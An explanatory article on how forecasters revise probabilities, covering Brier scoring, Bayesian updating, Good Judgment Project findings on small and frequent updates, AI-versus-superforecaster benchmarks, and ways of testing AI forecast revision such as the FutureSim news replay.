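# Measuring and training how AI systems revise their forecasts, with skilled human forecasters as the benchmark

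## Forecasts that change over time

Probabilistic forecasting means estimating the probability of a future event and later checking that estimate against what happened. Intelligence agencies, economists and hobbyists on public websites do it, and in the past few years AI systems have started to as well. Most tests of forecasting skill use one forecast per event, but someone who follows an event for weeks makes many, because news arrives and the deadline gets closer. A good first forecast can become outdated, and a forecaster who overreacts to every headline can end up less accurate than one who never read the news. AI systems now roughly match skilled humans on single forecasts, but separate tests are needed to measure how well they revise them.

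### Questions, series and scores

A forecasting question names an event, a deadline and a rule for deciding whether the event happened. For example, Metaculus, a forecasting website that also runs tournaments for AI systems, asked in early 2026 whether OpenAI would file papers with the US securities regulator for a stock market listing before March 15. A question "resolves" when its answer is known, and forecasters can revise their probabilities until then. A forecast series is the sequence of probabilities one forecaster gives for the same question, from the first forecast to resolution. An update is a change from one probability in the series to the next. A forecaster who gave the OpenAI question 30% in January, 40% after a report that the company had hired banks, and 5% in a final week without news would have a series of three forecasts and two updates.

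The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast. Lower is better. If a forecaster says 70% and the event happens, the error is 0.3 and the score is 0.09. If the event does not happen, the error is 0.7 and the score is 0.49. This version runs from 0 to 1, and most AI papers use it. Glenn Brier's original 1950 formula adds up the squared errors on every possible outcome, so it runs from 0 to 2. If the event happens, the 30% that the forecaster put on "no" adds another 0.09, and the score is 0.18. The papers of the Good Judgment Project, the main source of evidence on human forecasters, use this second scale. For yes-or-no questions, a score on the second scale is always double the score on the first. A score of 0.25 is therefore respectable on the second scale, but on the first it is what a forecaster gets by answering 50% to every question.

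A low Brier score requires more than calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. In Metaculus's tournament for AI systems in the second quarter of 2025, 80% of the yes-or-no questions resolved "no". A program that answered 20% every time would have been perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.16 on the 0 to 1 scale, but its forecasts would not have distinguished likely events from unlikely ones.

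A tournament can score each forecaster's latest forecast at one chosen moment, or it can score that forecast on every day the question is open and average the scores. Under daily averaging, a forecaster who reacts to news in the second week, when others take until the eighth, gains six weeks of better scores, but the same forecaster gains no advantage from reacting early if the only scored moment comes in the ninth week.

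### How much a forecast should move

Bayes' rule gives the right size for an update, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it will not. The rule is then a single multiplication:

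new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Evidence of the same strength should move a forecast by fewer percentage points when the forecast is already near 0 or 100%. For example, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 doubles the odds. It should move a forecaster at 20% from odds of 1:4 to 2:4, which is a probability of 33% and a change of 13 percentage points. It should move a forecaster at 95% from odds of 19:1 to 38:1, which is 97.4% and a change of only 2.4 points. A small change in percentage points therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the evidence was weak or the forecaster too cautious.

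Near the extremes, equally strong evidence also moves a forecast further toward 50% than away from it. For a forecaster at 95%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of one half lowers the forecast by 4.5 points, to 90.5%, while evidence with a likelihood ratio of two raises it by only 2.4 points. If the forecaster is right to be at 95%, evidence that raises the forecast is more likely than evidence that lowers it, by just enough that the next forecast will on average equal the present one.

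The formula is hard to apply to real news because forecasters have to estimate the likelihood ratio themselves, by judging how often such reports precede such events. They also have to count only what each report adds to the earlier ones. Two independent reports with a ratio of 2 each would raise a forecast from 20% to 33% and then to 50%. If the second report is only another newspaper repeating the same leak, the forecast should stay at 33%.

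The passing of time is evidence, even when there is no news. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a government will fall within 90 days, and that the risk is the same every day (about 0.4%). The government then has a 0.7 chance of surviving all 90 days and a 0.84 chance (the square root of 0.7) of surviving any 45 of them. If it is still in power after 45 days, the probability that it falls before the deadline is about 16%, and with ten days left it is about 4%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The government is certain to survive the first 45 days if it is going to last all 90, and has a probability of about 0.46 of surviving them if it is going to fall before the deadline. This likelihood ratio of 0.46 turns prior odds of 3 to 7 into a probability of about 16%.

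A forecaster who stays at 30% because "nothing has happened" is therefore underreacting and has a worse expected score. On day 45, the expected Brier score (0 to 1 scale) is 0.137 for someone at 16% and 0.155 for someone still at 30%. If the government does fall, the forecaster at 16% scores worse, with 0.70 against 0.49, but this happens in a minority of cases. This decay applies to events that could happen on any day before a deadline. A forecast about an election on day 90 shouldn't fall just because time passes, and a forecast that a minister will still be in office on day 90 should rise as the date approaches.

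### Skilled humans and AI forecasting systems

Much of what researchers know about good forecasters comes from work begun by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In the 1980s, as Harford recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), Tetlock began collecting checkable predictions from political and economic experts. The predictions turned out to be barely better than chance. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a far larger test, a tournament in which university teams competed to forecast geopolitical events. Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and colleagues entered a team of thousands of volunteers, the Good Judgment Project, and won. Volunteers could revise their forecasts for as long as a question stayed open, and the project averaged their daily scores, which gave them a reason to keep revising. The project called the top 2% of forecasters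 in a season superforecasters. They revised often and in small steps, which is why their updating has become a model for AI.

An AI forecasting system is a language model with a search tool and a set of instructions. Among the simplest are the in-house bots that Metaculus entered in its 2025 tournaments. They did one internet search, ran a prompt of about 30 lines five times and submitted a combination of the five answers. In each run, the model writes down the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, and one scenario each for "no" and "yes", then states a probability. The prompt includes a reminder that good forecasters lean towards the status quo because the world mostly changes slowly. It has slots for the question, the news and today's date, but not for an earlier forecast, so a bot that returns to a question a week later makes a new forecast without seeing its previous one.

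Commercial systems do much more research. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked one from the startup FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had started three subagents and read 16 websites. After five minutes and $8, it gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources. A system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. This agreement is reassuring, but nobody will know before 2040 whether any of the three forecasts was right.

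### Where AI stands in late 2026

The most direct comparison is FutureEval, the Metaculus tournament series for AI systems. Ten professional forecasters ("Pros"), whom Metaculus chose for their track records, answer some of the same questions as the bots, which cannot see the Pros' answers. Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros did not answer, then combines each group's forecasts into a team forecast, using the median for yes-or-no questions. The head-to-head score for a yes-or-no question is found by dividing the bot team's probability for the actual outcome by the Pro team's, then multiplying the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the Pros did better. At −20, the bots gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the Pros did, and at −1, about 99%.

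| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | p-value | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 0.036 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 0.079 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 0.001 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 0.00001 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 0.247 (one-sided) | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.935 (two-sided) | No |

The p-values for 2024 and 2025 come from the Metaculus overview *AI forecasting in 2026*, and the Summer result comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The bots showed no sign of catching up through mid-2025, though part of the 2025 decline may reflect the introduction of multiple-choice and numeric questions, which they handled badly. By the next comparison, in early 2026, the gap had almost closed. The Metaculus analysis of the Spring season found no significant difference, but this does not prove equality. The analysis used 99 shared questions,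 and its 95% confidence interval runs from −4.87 to 2.37. Wilson reports that in the summer, four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots, including the weak ones, scored −12.08.

ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute (Tetlock is its president), provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Its questions come partly from prediction markets and similar platforms and partly from databases such as economic time series. In October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 against 0.081 for superforecasters (on a scale of 0 to 1), and the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* projected parity for late 2026. In July 2026, earlier than projected, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable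 from the superforecasters. For the top system, from the company Cassi AI, a test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41. That October, Harford reported index scores of 68.8 for the best AI systems, 68.9 for superforecasters and 62.8 for ordinary people, where answering 50% every time scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100.

The superforecasters behind that 68.9 last answered questions in 2024. The AI systems are answering different ones, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. This is the main complaint in *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has an interest in the matter. But the Forecasting Research Institute concedes that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, raises a separate problem with the market questions, where entrants receive the current market price.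 As of August 11, 2026, none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark, including the superforecasters, had demonstrably beaten that price once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. An entrant could therefore get close to the top on these questions by copying the market, and its forecasts would change with the market even if it had no skill at updating.

Neither competition tests revision, so a system could reach parity with skilled human forecasters on both without ever revising a forecast. In the first FutureEval season, Metaculus (2024) kept each question open for 24 hours and counted only the final forecast. By the second quarter of 2025, bots had two hours to forecast and the Pros had two days, but Metaculus still scored only the forecast in place when the question closed. The 2026 seasons also score forecasts at a single moment. ForecastBench collects forecasts in rounds, each with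 a new sample of questions, so an entry is a batch of single forecasts.

The Metaculus Cup is the likely exception. This seasonal contest is open to humans and bots and adds new questions every week. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that Preseen's system came third in the Spring 2026 Cup and that on August 20 a bot called laertes led the Summer Cup, with AI systems in five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen but calls such standings "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests. Alexander (2026) goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, citing the Cup and ForecastBench as evidence that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional forecasting questions.

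Metaculus averages its scores over the lifetime of a question, according to its *Scores FAQ*. If the Cup follows this standard rule, as seems likely, forecasters lose points by leaving old forecasts in place, so the bots' high rankings are some evidence that they keep theirs current. Bots have a large advantage here because a program can check every question every morning. De Neufville describes Preseen's agent monitoring Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans, which few people would do for one question among dozens. But a bot can also earn a good average by making a fresh forecast each day without ever weighing the new evidence against yesterday's probability. The leaderboard gives only one total per entrant, so it doesn't separate well-judged updates from accurate first forecasts or frequent checking.

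## How skilled human forecasters revise

The Good Judgment Project recorded every forecast that its volunteers made between 2011 and 2015, so researchers can separate accurate first forecasts from well-judged updates. The Metaculus Cup leaderboard does not allow this. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) used the records to test whether the way people revise indicates how accurate they are. The most accurate forecasters revised often and in small steps. But their steps were small mostly because their first forecasts were good, and most people in the study would have ended with better forecasts if they had made larger updates.

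Earlier research gave reasons to expect better forecasters to make either larger or smaller updates. In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards argued that people change their estimates in the right direction but not far enough. If so, better forecasters should make larger updates. Other psychologists found that people give too much weight to recent and memorable information, and economists found signs that stock markets overreact to news. If overreaction is the greater danger, better forecasters should make smaller updates.

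### Measuring how people revise

The study covers 481 questions from four seasons of the tournament, half of which stayed open for 81 days or longer. The 515 forecasters in the main sample had all updated at least once on ten or more questions, and they worked alone, without seeing anyone else's probabilities. The project ranked them on accuracy and paid them a flat amount in gift certificates for taking part, with no extra pay for revising.

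Atanasov and colleagues explain their measures with a question about whether Bashar al-Assad would cease to be president of Syria by May 1, 2020. Suppose a forecaster enters 25%, later enters 25% again, then moves to 45% and finally to 9%. The second entry is a confirmation, so a quarter of the entries are confirmations. Update frequency is three, because the forecaster gave three distinct forecasts. The two updates are 20 and 36 percentage points, so the update size is their average, 28 points. If someone forecasts only once on a question, the frequency is one and there is no update size. The researchers averaged each measure over all of a person's questions.

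Most people revised much less than this. The average forecaster made 2.0 forecasts per question, an initial forecast and one update, over about three months. The average update was 20 points, and 19% of entries were confirmations.

The scores are daily averages on the 0 to 2 Brier scale, where always answering 50% gives 0.5. People chose which questions to answer, so the researchers compared each score with other people's scores on the same question to keep anyone from gaining by choosing easy ones.

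If little happened to change the outlook on a person's questions, that person could look like a small updater and also score well. To rule this out, the researchers randomly split each person's questions into two halves, measured updating habits on one half and accuracy on the other, then swapped the halves. They repeated the random split 50 times and reported a typical result.

The habits were very stable. Between the two halves, the correlation was 0.98 for update frequency, 0.83 for confirmation rate and 0.79 for update size, compared with 0.75 for accuracy. A person who made large updates on one set of questions therefore tended to make them on another, and the researchers could measure this habit at least as reliably as accuracy.

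### Frequent, small updates go with accuracy

Forecasters who made larger updates on one half of the questions had worse Brier scores on the other half (a correlation of 0.45), while those who updated more often had better scores (−0.32). These are strong associations for this kind of research. In the same tournament, a test of abstract reasoning had a correlation of −0.23 with Brier scores, and tests of political knowledge had correlations of about −0.2. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviewed dozens of possible signs of forecasting skill and found a median absolute correlation of 0.20, excluding measures based on past accuracy.

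Mellers and colleagues had already reported in 2015 that frequent updaters in the project were more accurate, and Chang and colleagues examined the same link in 2016. Atanasov and Himmelstein list a correlation of −0.49 from the 2015 study. That is stronger than the later −0.32, but the two analyses used different seasons and somewhat different rules for whom to include. *Small steps to accuracy* was the first to test update size and confirmations.

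Some of these habits occur together. Frequent updaters tended to take smaller steps, for example, though the correlation was only −0.26. Atanasov and colleagues therefore used a regression to estimate how much each habit matters when the others stay the same. Their baseline is an untrained forecaster with average habits, whose predicted Brier score is 0.36. The table gives the predicted score for a forecaster one standard deviation below or above average on a single habit.

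| Habit | One standard deviation below average | One standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|
| Update frequency | 0.39 (1.1 forecasts per question) | 0.33 (2.8 forecasts per question) |
| Update size | 0.33 (10 points) | 0.39 (31 points) |
| Confirmation rate | 0.35 (1% of entries) | 0.37 (37% of entries) |

Update frequency and size matter about equally here, and confirmations matter much less. The confirmation rate alone had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). Confirming often was linked to slightly worse scores only in the regression, because people who confirmed often also updated often, and the better scores that went with updating hid the link. The link was not statistically significant among superforecasters, or when the researchers analysed different types of question separately.

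The finding on confirmations should not be applied to AI. A person who looks at a question and enters the same number again may be reluctant to reconsider, but a program that runs every morning will often find no news, and it should then repeat its forecast if the passing of time carries little information on that question.

The researchers also split the forecasters into four groups by whether they were above or below the median on frequency (1.6 forecasts per question) and on size (19 points). The scores below come from questions not used to form the groups.

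| Group | Forecasters | Brier score (0 to 2) | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, frequent updates | 164 | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |
| Large, frequent updates | 93 | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small, infrequent updates | 94 | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large, infrequent updates | 164 | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |

The last two columns show the calibration error and discrimination behind each Brier score. Lower calibration error is better. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, and higher is better. The Brier score equals a constant for the difficulty of the questions (0.583 here), plus the calibration error, minus the discrimination. Discrimination accounts for 0.119 of the 0.140 gap between the best and worst groups, and calibration for the other 0.021. Forecasters who made small, frequent updates were better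 calibrated, but their main advantage was in telling which events were likely.

Updating habits are most useful as a sign of skill when a forecaster has no track record. When the researchers added each person's accuracy on the first half of the questions to the regression, the coefficient for update size fell by three quarters, from 0.098 to 0.024, and the coefficient for update frequency fell by about half. If a forecaster already has many scored forecasts, the size of their updates adds little information about their skill.

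### Superforecasters and the 3.5-point figure

The main sample includes future superforecasters only in the seasons before they earned the title. Atanasov and colleagues separately analysed the forecasts that 175 of them made afterwards. These 175 made 5.1 forecasts per question, compared with 2.0 in the main sample, and their average update was 11 points instead of 20.

This comparison reflects circumstances as well as skill. By then all the superforecasters had received training, and they worked in teams of 12 to 15 people who shared news and criticised each other's reasoning. Teamwork alone probably doesn't explain how often they revised. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report that ordinary teams made 1.6 predictions per question in the second season and people working alone made 1.4. The first 60 superforecasters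 made 7.8 that season. That is higher than 5.1, perhaps because it covers a single season, and it may also include confirmations.

Among superforecasters, the link between small updates and accuracy was as strong as in the main sample (a coefficient of 0.100, against 0.098). The link between frequent updates and accuracy was a third weaker and no longer statistically significant, but with only 175 people, this is weak evidence that the link is really weaker for superforecasters. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that extra updates bring less and less benefit, and could even do harm if people start reacting to irrelevant news. This matters for AI systems that can easily revise every day, because the benefit of going from one forecast per question to three does not show that going from 30 to 90 would help.

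Atanasov and colleagues found that superforecasters changed their forecasts by 11 percentage points on average, more than three times the 3.5 points often given in popular summaries. The lower figure seems to come from Tetlock and Gardner's book *Superforecasting* (2015), where it describes one forecaster's many updates on one question. It would also be an odd average for the whole group. Superforecasters made 5.1 forecasts per question, or about four updates, and four updates of 3.5 points can move a forecast by at most 14 points, which isn't enough to bring a forecast of 30% close to zero by the deadline.

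### Why small steps go with accuracy

Atanasov and colleagues scored each person's first and last forecasts separately. People who made smaller updates were more accurate from the start. When update size was one standard deviation smaller, first forecasts were better by 0.12 standard deviations, but last forecasts by only 0.04. Update frequency was unrelated to the accuracy of first forecasts, but people who updated more often made last forecasts that were better by 0.18 standard deviations.

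Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters started well ahead of untrained people working alone. On questions that stayed open for at least a month, superforecasters' first-week forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.25. The untrained people scored 0.26 in the final week, when they had far more information. Superforecasters improved to 0.07 by the final week, so they also gained a lot from revising.

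A good first forecast leads to small updates because there is less to correct. Suppose two people forecast whether a government will fall within three months, and it survives. One starts at 12%, because governments of this kind seldom fall, and gradually moves down to 2%. The other reads an alarming article and starts at 50%, then moves to 20% and later to 2%. The second person's updates average 24 points, while the first person's total only 10 points unless some reverse direction. The second person was right to make large updates, because the initial forecast of 50% was a mistake.

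Update size also depends on where on the scale a forecast lies, since equally strong evidence moves a forecast by fewer percentage points near 0 or 100% than near 50%. Atanasov and colleagues measured updates in percentage points and, in a check, in squared percentage points, but neither measure corrects for this. As a result, someone who correctly puts most events near 0 or 100% will look like a cautious updater even if they react fully to every piece of news.

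The data give little support to another possible explanation for small updates, that skilled forecasters read more and so react to many minor reports instead of a few major ones. Small updaters did not click on more of the website's news links, and how often forecasters updated explained less than 8% of the variation in update size. Small updaters stood out for their higher scores on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Frequent updaters did read more, and they also logged in more often, knew more about politics and scored higher on open-mindedness. Small updates and frequent updates thus seem to reflect different strengths.

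Frequent updaters do better partly because they don't leave old forecasts in place. Mellers and colleagues found that when people gave a forecast of 100%, they were right about 70% of the time in the first fifth of a question's life and about 90% of the time in the last fifth. The researchers attribute the overconfidence at 100% to a lack of updating.

### Would smaller updates have helped?

If small steps caused accuracy, shrinking people's updates should improve their scores. Atanasov and colleagues tested this in a simulation that kept each person's first forecast and changed all later updates by the same percentage, from 30% smaller to 30% larger. In the al-Assad example, the series of 25%, 45% and 9% becomes 25%, 51% and 4.2% when updates are 30% larger, and 25%, 39% and 13.8% when they are 30% smaller. They limited results to between 0% and 100%, then scored the last forecast in each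 series.

Smaller updates made the scores worse by up to 4%, while updates 20 to 30% larger improved them by only 0.3% on average. Even the people who already made small updates would have improved their scores by 0.7% with larger ones. Larger updates would have improved the last forecasts of 65% of forecasters, and smaller updates those of 25%. None of the changes helped the remaining 10%. The best change for the median forecaster was to make updates 10% larger.

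The simulation has a limitation that follows from simple arithmetic. All the updates in a series add up to the difference between the last forecast and the first. If every update is multiplied by the same factor, then, apart from any cutting off at 0 or 100%:

simulated last forecast = first forecast + factor × (actual last forecast − first forecast)

The forecasts in between therefore don't affect the simulation. If a forecaster jumps from 20% to 60% because of a headline and returns to 20% a week later, the simulated last forecast is 20% whatever the factor, even though the jump would have hurt the forecaster's daily scores. The simulation shows that people's last forecasts were, on average, slightly too close to their first ones. It can't show whether they overreacted along the way, though a separate test of excess movement suggests that many did.

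Even with this limitation, the result is strong evidence against treating small updates as a technique. The small updaters' last forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.22, about a quarter lower than the large updaters' 0.29. Rescaling everyone's updates improved scores by 0.3% at best. An organisation that wants better forecasts would gain far more by finding people who make small updates than by asking its existing forecasters to make them. Atanasov and colleagues warn against expecting people to become more accurate when advised to make small updates.

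A developer could read that superforecasters revise their forecasts by 11 percentage points on average and forbid an AI system to move by more than that in one update. If the system's first forecasts were as good as theirs, the limit would seldom matter. But if it started at 60% on a question where the evidence supported 10%, it would need at least five updates to get there.

### What training changed

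The project also tested ways to make people more accurate. In the first season, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,600 people to no training, scenario training or probability training. Each course took about 45 minutes. The scenario course taught people to consider more possible futures, use decision trees and avoid predicting too much change. The probability course taught them to look for comparable past cases, average estimates from different sources such as polls, models and expert panels, and watch for errors such as overconfidence and neglecting base rates (how often a given kind of event has happened in comparable cases).

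Both courses improved accuracy, but the probability course improved it more. Among people working alone, it lowered the average Brier score from 0.44 to 0.40 for forecasts made in the first week of a question, and from 0.31 to 0.29 for those made in the last week. In the second season the project kept only the probability course, which improved accuracy again. The benefit remained when Mellers and colleagues controlled for how many forecasts people made and when they made the first one, so the course probably did more than make people check their questions more often. Atanasov and colleagues report that training lasted about an hour and improved accuracy by about 8 to 10% over all four seasons.

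In the main sample of 515, trained forecasters also made updates that were 12% smaller on average (p = 0.012). They updated 15% more often, but this difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.075). Nobody had told them to make smaller updates. In Scientific American's *How the Best Forecasters Predict Events Such as Election Outcomes*, Atanasov explains that the course taught general lessons. For example, forecasters should average two polls that disagree instead of choosing the one they prefer, and should ask how often similar cases have turned out the same way before studying what is special about a case.

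The lessons on averaging and base rates could both lead to smaller updates. A forecaster who averages a surprising new poll with an older one will move about half as far as one who adopts the new poll. Starting from a base rate is likely to improve the first forecast, which leaves less to correct later.

Atanasov and colleagues then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the benefit of training came through smaller updates. Training reduced update size by 0.22 standard deviations. Among people with the same training status, each standard deviation reduction in update size was associated with a Brier score that was better by 0.13 standard deviations. Multiplying these gives about 0.029, which is 29% of training's total effect of 0.098 on accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from 9 to 55%. The same calculation for update frequency gives 17%, with an interval that includes zero.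 The two percentages come from separate models, so they can't be added to get a combined share.

The paper concludes from this that training led people to update in smaller increments, "which in turn boosted accuracy". The experiment supports only part of that conclusion. Because the researchers randomly assigned training, the results are good evidence that it improved accuracy and some evidence that it reduced update size. But they did not randomly assign people to make smaller or larger updates. The calculation treats the 0.13 correlation as a causal effect, which is valid only if nothing else affects both update size and accuracy among people with the same training.

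That assumption is doubtful because training may also have improved people's first forecasts. If it taught them to start from base rates, their first forecasts would be better, which would both improve their scores and shrink their updates. Mediation analysis would then attribute to smaller updates a gain that came from better first forecasts. This could explain all of the 29%. Shrinking updates had no general benefit in the simulation, which makes this explanation more plausible.

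A smaller problem is that the sample includes only people who updated on at least ten questions. Training may affect how many people reach that number, so the trained and untrained people in the sample may differ in ways that random assignment would normally prevent. The results from Mellers and colleagues are safer evidence that training works, because they did not select participants by how often they updated.

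To find out whether smaller updates improve accuracy, researchers would have to change update size directly, for example by asking a randomly chosen half of forecasters to move only half as far as they intended. Until someone does this, it is safest to copy the content of the training. Teaching forecasters to use base rates and averaging improved their accuracy in a randomised experiment, and they also made smaller updates.

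### Where the pattern may not hold

Timing mattered for 92% of the tournament's questions, usually because they asked whether something would happen before a given date. Of the questions with a clear status quo, 77% ended with no change. Overall, 73% of questions both depended on timing and ended in the status quo. On such questions it is usually right to start with a low probability and lower it in small steps as the deadline approaches, so the tournament favoured people who forecast this way.

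Atanasov and colleagues repeated their regression separately for time-bound questions that ended in the status quo and for all other questions. In the first group, update size had a coefficient of 0.087, close to the main result. In the second, it was 0.028 with a standard error of 0.022, so it could easily be zero. This estimate is less precise because only 165 people had answered enough of the other questions, but the coefficient is also two thirds smaller. The coefficients for update frequency were much closer to each other, at −0.053 and −0.045. The advice to revise often therefore has broader support than the idea that small steps indicate skill.

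The researchers write that their results would hold even if more questions had ended in change, and note that the tournament covered sudden events such as the Arab Spring and the Greek financial crisis. But their own figures only weakly support the claim that the results on update size would hold.

Gradual revision can move a forecast away from the eventual outcome, as it did on one question from the first season. The question was whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of 2011. Mellers and colleagues recount that the best forecasters began in September at roughly 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and gradually lowered their forecasts as weeks passed without such an event. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved "yes".

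Trained teams had an average Brier score of 1.44 on this question, about what someone would get by staying at 15% throughout. Untrained people working alone did slightly better, with 1.31, the score for staying at about 19%. The trained teams had not necessarily made a mistake. Events with a 15% chance happen about one time in seven, and when they do, forecasters who were right to say 15% score badly. One question like this, or even a handful, can't show whether someone updates well.

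In some fields, large updates are a normal part of good forecasting. Atanasov and colleagues cite professional sport, where one event can decide a game, and clinical trials, where the public learns little for months and then receives a decisive result. A skilled forecaster of drug approvals might hardly change a forecast for a year and then raise it from 55% to 95% in a day. In the four-group table, that person would belong with the large, infrequent updaters, who had the worst scores in geopolitics.

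The result on update size also has little independent confirmation. Atanasov and Himmelstein collected 89 correlations from 16 manuscripts, and the only ones for update size come from *Small steps to accuracy*. The correlations for update frequency come from that paper and the 2015 study. Both used Good Judgment data, as does the new analysis that Atanasov and Himmelstein add. They describe all these relationships as correlational and consider them more useful for organisers who want to find good forecasters than for forecasters who want to improve.

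## Collecting a series of forecasts from an AI

Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project returned to old questions on their own, so the project only had to save their forecasts. An AI model forecasts only when someone runs it, and it sees only the earlier forecasts that the tester or the surrounding software passes on. Testers therefore have to decide which earlier forecasts the model sees, where its news comes from, how it states probabilities, and on which dates it forecasts. Any of these choices can produce meaningless updates or hide real changes in the model's forecast.

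### Memory

A tester can ask the model for a fresh forecast on every date, giving it the question, the date and the news but none of its earlier answers. The runs are independent, so a mistake on one date can't affect the next. Metaculus's in-house bots work this way. So does the EvolveCast test in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025), which compares a forecast made without a news item to a fresh one made with it.

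A model without an earlier probability has nothing to revise. People who revise a forecast can stick too closely to their old number, or react again to a report that already changed their forecast last week. A model forecasting from scratch can't make either mistake, so its forecast can't show whether it would make them when revising.

Including the old probability in the prompt makes both possible. The tester can also vary that number, for example by showing 20% in one run and 60% in another with the same news, to see how much the starting point matters. But the number alone doesn't show what evidence it was based on. Suppose a leaked document has already raised the forecast to 33%, and the tester later shows the model "33%" and another newspaper's story about the same leak. Nothing in the prompt shows that the 33% already takes the leak into account. The tester should also include the date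 of the old forecast and the main evidence behind it.

An agent that keeps its own notes works most like a person, since it can record both its probability and its reasons. But a bad update may come from bad notes instead of bad judgment, and the tester has to save the notes from every date to find out which.

The wording of the request also matters, because "Update your forecast in light of this article" suggests that the number should change. The prompt in *AlphaBet* (2026), a project that trains forecasting agents, avoids this by stating that "numerical movement is not evidence of a good update" and that an unchanged forecast is acceptable if there is a reason for it.

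### Evidence

Supplying a single news item gives the tester the most control, because every model reads the same text and the tester knows what caused a forecast to change. But the model doesn't have to find the item or decide that it matters, because the tester has already done both.

Supplying all the news so far removes some of that help and suits fresh forecasts, which need the whole background. But the amount of text can itself influence the forecast. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) reports that the average forecast of small models rose from 20% with no retrieved articles to 46% with three to five, although only 15% of the events happened. Questions with more coverage may differ from the others, but Lu and Zhang treat most of this rise as a bias.

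Letting the agent search for itself is the most realistic option, and it tests searching and judgment together. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes five runs of one agent on whether WorldAtlas.com would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. All five began at 50%, but their searches returned different pages, and the final forecasts had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. One run fell to 5%, rose to 65% after finding the president's order to rename the gulf, and finished at 28% because the site used static map images that would take years to replace. The site did not make the change in time.

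Those jumps all happened within one research session, with the same cutoff date for news. They show an agent finding information that was already available, so they don't belong in a forecast series, which should contain only the forecast the agent submits on each date. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) also tracks probabilities within a session, and notes that the last recorded probability can differ from the submitted one.

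To test judgment separately from search, a tester can save the articles that one agent found and give them to other models in the same order. A tester can also build a replay, which recreates the news as it stood on each past date and lets agents search it day by day.

### FutureSim, a replay of three months of news

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak et al., 2026) is the most complete replay so far. The simulation runs from December 24, 2025 to late March 2026. A language model wrote its 330 questions, such as who would become Nepal's prime minister, from Al Jazeera articles. Agents can search 7.1 million older news articles on the first day and about 244,000 more that arrive during the simulation, but they can't access the live web. Each day, an agent can read articles, submit or revise any forecast, learn the answers to questions that have resolved, and move on to the next day.

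The questions have no fixed list of answers, so an agent names up to five possible outcomes and gives each a probability. Its score is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors on those outcomes, plus the squared error on the true outcome if the agent didn't name it. An agent scores 1 if it is certain of the right answer, 0 if it makes no forecast, and −1 if it is certain of a wrong answer.

Goel and colleagues ran GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.6 Plus three times each. Each model ran in a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. The researchers started with the coding harnesses that developers normally use for these models. GPT 5.5 did best, and by the end the answer it gave the highest probability was right on about 25% of questions. The three open-weight models (DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen) had negative scores, so they would have done better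 by not forecasting. The questions were hard, and on 229 of the 330, all four of the best agents ended with a wrong top answer.

In early trials, two of the models, DeepSeek and Qwen, submitted forecasts on the first day and then advanced the calendar without revising them, so the researchers added instructions encouraging updates. In a custom harness with structured notes and a daily routine, the open-weight models reached positive scores. How often an AI updates therefore depends partly on its harness, and a tester should report the harness along with the update frequency.

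Goel and colleagues then removed parts of the set-up to see what each contributed:

- **New articles.** With no news after the first day, GPT 5.5's final accuracy was 17.9% instead of 24.8%. It kept revising anyway and became more confident without new evidence, which pushed its score below zero.
- **Notes.** All three models in this test did worse when they couldn't write notes. They could presumably still see their current forecasts in the question file, so this roughly compares an old probability alone with an old probability plus reasons. Agents with notes more often kept a sensible forecast when a search found only weak evidence. But some agents also treated their own earlier reasoning as established fact, which led to overconfident mistakes.
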